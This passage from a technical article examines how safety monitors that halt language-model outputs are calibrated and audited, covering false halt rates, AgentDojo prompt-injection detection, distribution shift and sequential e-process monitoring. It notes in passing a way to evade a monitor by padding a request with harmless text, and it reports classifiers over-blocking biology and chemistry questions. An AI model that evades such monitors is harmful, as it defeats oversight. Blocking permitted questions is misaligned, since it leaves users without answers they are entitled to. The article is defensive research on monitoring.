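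The operator should also keep some allowance at every look that can still prevent harm, even if past data suggest the look is worthless. In the early-onset example, the best plan gives the third look no allowance. An attacker who discovered this could get any harmful text past the monitor by asking for 400 tokens of harmless introduction first.

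## Why can a calibrated false halt rate fail in use?

A threshold calibrated for a 1% false halt rate keeps to that rate only on generations like those in the calibration set. People use a model for whole conversations and tasks, which contain many generations, so the chance of at least one false halt can be well above 1%. Their questions also change over time, and some people ask mostly about subjects that the monitor scores high. The operator may not notice that the rate has risen, because once a generation is halted, no one can see whether it would have stayed harmless.

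### One percent of what?

Suppose three monitors check every answer, one each for weapons, self-harm and fraud. Each has a false halt rate of 1% per answer, and any of them can trigger a halt. A harmless conversation with ten answers then has 30 chances of a false halt. The table applies the formula for independent looks and the upper limit that holds under any dependence.

| Unit | Chances | False halt rate if independent | Upper limit |
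|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, one monitor | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| One answer, three monitors | 3 | 3.0% | 3% |
| Ten answers, one monitor | 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
| Ten answers, three monitors | 30 | 26.0% | 30% |
| Five such conversations | 150 | 77.9% | 100% |

The true rates are probably lower than those calculated by assuming independence, because the answers in a conversation usually share a subject. But an operator who wants to stop at most 1% of harmless conversations cannot do so by calibrating each monitor to stop 1% of harmless answers. Dividing 1% by 30 would meet the limit however the checks depend on each other, but the operator would need at least 2,999 harmless answers to set each threshold. The operator needs only 99 complete harmless conversations to replay all three monitors and calibrate the largest excess over their thresholds, as described earlier.

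Each retry is another chance for a false halt, and a question that has been falsely halted once is more likely than average to be halted again. Suppose 2% of harmless questions have a 50% chance of a false halt and the rest have none. The average false halt rate is 1%, but a user who loses an answer and asks again has a 50% chance of losing the next one. Agents also retry. The strictest guardrail tested in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sends a blocked action back to the agent for revision, then checks the revised action. On office-style tasks, agents used about 6.3 times as many tokens per task with this guardrail as with none.

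Published rates are hard to compare because they use different units. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. According to its help pages, the classifiers check every request. If a session had 20 requests and the triggers were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for an earlier model is a share of queries, so it can't be compared directly with the 5%.

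### A good ranking with no detections

Gao's experiments show how a monitor with a promising score can still fail as an alarm. Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance by its *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at a low false halt rate. Suppose 5% of harmless generations score higher than every harmful one, and the other 95% score lower than every harmful one. The AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold that halts fewer than 5% of harmless generations halts no harmful ones.

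Gao tested monitors on four tasks and set thresholds with the order-statistic rule and a delta of 5%. Most of the rows below are for a monitor that combines visible text with the model's internal activations.

| Task | AUROC | False alarms, 5% limit | Caught, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit | Caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising high-stakes inputs | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
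| Predicting a model's refusals | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| AgentDojo, combined monitor | 0.799 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
| AgentDojo, averaged activations | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activations only | 0.874 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the results an agent gets from its tools. Just after the agent (Qwen2.5-7B) read such a result, the monitor predicted whether the agent would carry out the attacker's instructions. Gao ran each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if any of its safe runs scored above the threshold, and as a detection if any of its unsafe runs did. Of the 82 cases, 75 had safe runs and 38 had unsafe runs, including 31 that had both and counted in both groups.

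The probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% limit it detected none of the 38 unsafe cases. Part of the reason is that the AUROC compares single runs, while the threshold had to be high enough for the highest score among up to ten safe runs.

Three other monitors exceeded the 10% limit on false halts. One used activations at the last token, another used visible text and other visible information, and the third combined both. Their threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, which new safe cases should exceed about 5% of the time, so about four false alarms were expected in the 75 safe test cases. The monitors raised 14, 15 and 15, or 18.7% to 20.0%. Gao calculates that 14 or more would happen by chance only 0.17% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same source.

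On ST-WebAgentBench, where agents operate customer-management software, the 23 independent harmless units mentioned earlier were too few to set a threshold at either limit. Having many scores does not make up for having few independent units. The test set contained 2,237 scored actions but only 28 independent harmless units.

Gao labels the AgentDojo test as having insufficient support because it had 38 unsafe cases and the plan required at least 40. Gao also cautions that the test covers one small model, one kind of attack and four sparse groups of tasks. With 38 cases, a probe that detects none could still have a true detection rate of up to about 9%. Results were more encouraging on the two tasks at the top of the table, where the combined monitor stayed within both limits and caught more than the text-only monitor at the 5% limit.

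The ten-run unit is a stress test for systems that may retry a task. It does not estimate what happens when an agent runs once, or when the operator stops all further attempts after the first alarm. Gao later repeated the analysis with fewer runs per case and new thresholds. These are the results for the text-only monitor:

| Runs per case | Unsafe cases | Caught, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit | Caught, 10% limit |
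|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 36% | 8.8% | 64% |
| 3 | 31 | 19% | 12.7% | 74% |
| 5 | 33 | 9% | 12.1% | 67% |
| 10 | 38 | 5% | 20.0% | 58% |

The single-run row is one of ten possible versions. Only four had enough harmless cases to set a threshold at the 5% limit, and at the 10% limit the share caught ranged from 5% to 94%. So the experiment is better evidence that the unit matters than of how well any of these monitors would work in ordinary deployment.

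In another exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor specifically to perform well at false alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81% instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A version tuned for the 5% limit caught 57%, compared with 72% for the original monitor.

### When the traffic changes

Gao's calibration and test sets for AgentDojo used the same agent, attack and frozen monitor, but different user tasks. That difference alone may have raised the scores, even though nobody deliberately introduced a shift. Cases that share a user task may also resemble each other, in which case the 100 calibration cases gave less information than 100 independent ones would.

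The false halt rate can also change when the mix of subjects in live traffic changes. Suppose 5% of harmless questions are about biology, and the monitor halts 10.5% of those and 0.5% of the rest, for an overall false halt rate of 1%. If exam season raises the share of biology questions to 20%, the overall rate rises to 2.5%, even though the monitor and its threshold are the same. When only the mix of subjects changes, the operator can reweight the calibration set to match current traffic, but reweighting can't account for a subject that is missing from the calibration set.

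The monitor checks longer outputs more times, and their scores may also be unlike any in the calibration set. One of the Gemini probes described earlier, with a threshold chosen on short prompts, had false positives on 82% of very long ones.

A new version of the model can change the monitor's scores even if users ask the same questions. It may write longer answers, or discuss dangers more openly before giving safety advice. A probe's scores are particularly likely to change, because the new version may produce different activations for the same text.

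Updating the monitor also invalidates its old calibration. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes retraining a cybersecurity classifier after Amazon researchers found a way around it. The new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Users also adapt to the monitor by rewording harmless questions to avoid a halt or looking for harmful wording that scores low.

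### A low average and a blocked subject

In the biology example, the 1% average was correct before exam season, but biology students were losing more than one answer in ten. Real systems have shown larger gaps. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described classifiers that Anthropic trained to block help with chemical weapons:

| Harmless material | Blocked by the classifiers |
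|---|---|
| 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai | 0.38% more than without classifiers |
| 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4%, beyond the 3.6% that the model itself refused |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark | 26.05% |

The thresholds had to keep false positives within set limits on WildChat and on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful. Neither limit was specific to advanced chemistry. Sharma and colleagues attribute the high GPQA rate mainly to the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry. At the same share of blocked attacks, larger classifiers generally had lower false positive rates on both sets of chemistry questions.

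The overall refusal rate fell to 0.05% in the later system of Cunningham and colleagues, but a chemist cannot infer their own refusal rate from a low overall rate. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions even though Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. The August 2026 update mainly helped with everyday health questions, education and clinical work, while queries about virology and molecular design still went to a less capable model.

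An anonymous, undated test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 15 exam questions from each of eight subjects to Fable 5. The safeguards blocked all 15 in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. The samples are tiny, and Anthropic may have changed the classifier since. The overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on which subjects the tester picked.

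A benchmark's average can also hide differences between groups of tasks. At the 5% limit on AgentDojo, Gao's text-only monitor raised false alarms on two cases, or 2.7% of those with safe runs. Both were tasks set in Slack, a workplace messaging program, where the rate was 14.3%. Two cases are too few to establish the rate for Slack, but the overall figure doesn't show that it is low. Setting a separate limit for each group would address this, but several of AgentDojo's groups had too few cases to calibrate one.

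### The missing ending

When the monitor halts the gardener's answer at token 400, a reviewer can read the passage about poisoning symptoms but not the first-aid advice that would have followed, so the reviewer has to guess whether the halt was false.

Leaving halted generations out of the calibration set raises the false halt rate with each recalibration. Suppose an operator recalibrates every month for a 1% false halt rate, using only harmless generations that ran to the end. The monitor has already removed the 1% with the highest scores, so the new threshold halts another 1% of the remainder. The true rate rises to 1.99% in the second month and 9.6% by the tenth, while the rate measured on each month's calibration set stays at 1%.

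Error rates from evaluations can also leave out refusals. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen genetic sequences, using 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18. The error rates cover only the sequences that each model assessed. Sonnet 5's false positive rate therefore omits 37 of the 100 harmless sequences, which understates the burden on users if a refusal leaves them without a result. These refusals may have come from the models themselves rather than from a monitor.

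### Finishing a random sample out of sight

An operator can recover the endings that halts cut off by letting the model finish a random sample of halted generations in the background. The user still sees the usual refusal. The monitor keeps scoring to the end, and reviewers then label the complete text.

Suppose the monitor halts 1,200 of a million generations in a month. The operator lets a random 300 of the halted generations run to completion, and reviewers judge 240 of them, or 80%, to be harmless. This suggests that about 960 of the 1,200 halts were false, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 54. If harm is rare, nearly all of the million generations were harmless, so the false halt rate is about 960 in a million, or 0.096%.

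The same sample keeps the threshold from drifting each month. The operator adds the 240 harmless generations to the calibration data and counts each one four times, because the sample contained a quarter of the halts. For an uncommon subject, the operator can finish a larger share of the halted generations and give each one less weight.

The operator can have the model finish a halted generation later. The model chooses tokens partly at random, so a later continuation from the same model, prefix and settings comes from the same distribution as the one the user would have seen. Agent runs are harder to finish, because doing so could mean sending a payment or deleting files. The operator needs a simulated environment for them, which may not respond as the real one would have. Finishing harmful generations also creates text that the operator must store securely, and users may object to reviewers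 reading their conversations.

A new monitor that runs in the background on all traffic, as in Cunningham and colleagues' work, halts nothing, so no outputs lose their endings to it. But users see whatever it would have stopped, so another safeguard has to protect them during the trial.

### Watching the deployed rate

An operator who keeps checking whether the false halt rate has risen faces the same repeated-testing problem as the monitor, but across generations rather than within one. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that testing a model every day at p < 0.05 will almost certainly produce a false alarm within a year, even if nothing has changed.

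An e-process can do the watching. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use one in which a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the error rate is above a limit ε. After each generation, the money becomes

M_t = M_{t−1} × (1 + λ(z_t − ε))

Here z_t is 1 if the generation was a false halt and 0 otherwise. The operator chooses the stake λ before seeing each result, with 0 ≤ λ < 1/ε. If the expected false halt rate given past results never exceeds ε, the bet is never favourable. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, however often the operator checks.

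With a limit of 1% and a stake of about 1.01, each false halt doubles the money, and each generation without one reduces it by about 1%. With δ = 5%, the operator gets an alert when the money reaches $20. This takes about 800 generations on average if the false halt rate has risen to 2%, and about 130 if it has risen to 5%.

The method needs to know z_t after every generation, but the operator needs to label only the halted ones, because a generation that the monitor did not halt cannot be a false halt. In the 800 generations above, that means labeling about 16 false halts plus any correct halts. Labeling only the halts measures false halts as a share of all generations, which is almost the same as the false halt rate when harm is rare. To label a halted generation, the operator still has to let it finish out of the user's sight. If reviewers can label only a quarter of the halts, chosen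 at random, each false halt they find can count as four, but the method then uses smaller stakes and alerts the operator later.

A long period with few false halts can delay the alert when the rate later rises. If the false halt rate is 0.5% for 1,000 generations, a test that bets a fixed stake is left with about a tenth of a cent, and it then takes about 2,500 generations to detect a rise to 2% instead of 800. Timans and colleagues reduce this problem by setting the stake from recent results and betting nothing while the measured rate is below the limit. They tested the method on image classifiers and ship turbine data, not on language models. The e-process took longer to react than a simple running average of errors, but it kept false alarms within the limit and the running average did not.

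Farran's test, by contrast, looks for a change in how well a model's predicted probabilities match outcomes. A monitor with a 5% false halt rate from its first day, instead of the promised 1%, would set off the test of Timans and colleagues but could pass Farran's indefinitely. Farran's method also needs outcomes, so missing endings are a problem for it too. In simulations it detected changes about as often as the best existing detectors, but it was much slower when the change affected only some kinds of input. For a monitor, such a change could be a rise in false halts on a single subject.

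The operator can test each subject separately to catch such a rise. Keeping the overall chance of a false alert at 5% across 20 subjects requires raising the alert level for each from $20 to $400, which roughly doubles the detection time. A rare subject also has few generations per day, so even a large rise could go unnoticed for weeks.

An operator can see the share of generations halted and the distribution of their scores immediately, without labels. If halts jump from 0.1% to 0.2% of traffic overnight, the cause could be a wave of attacks or a popular new biology course. To find out which, the operator has to read some of the halted generations to the end.
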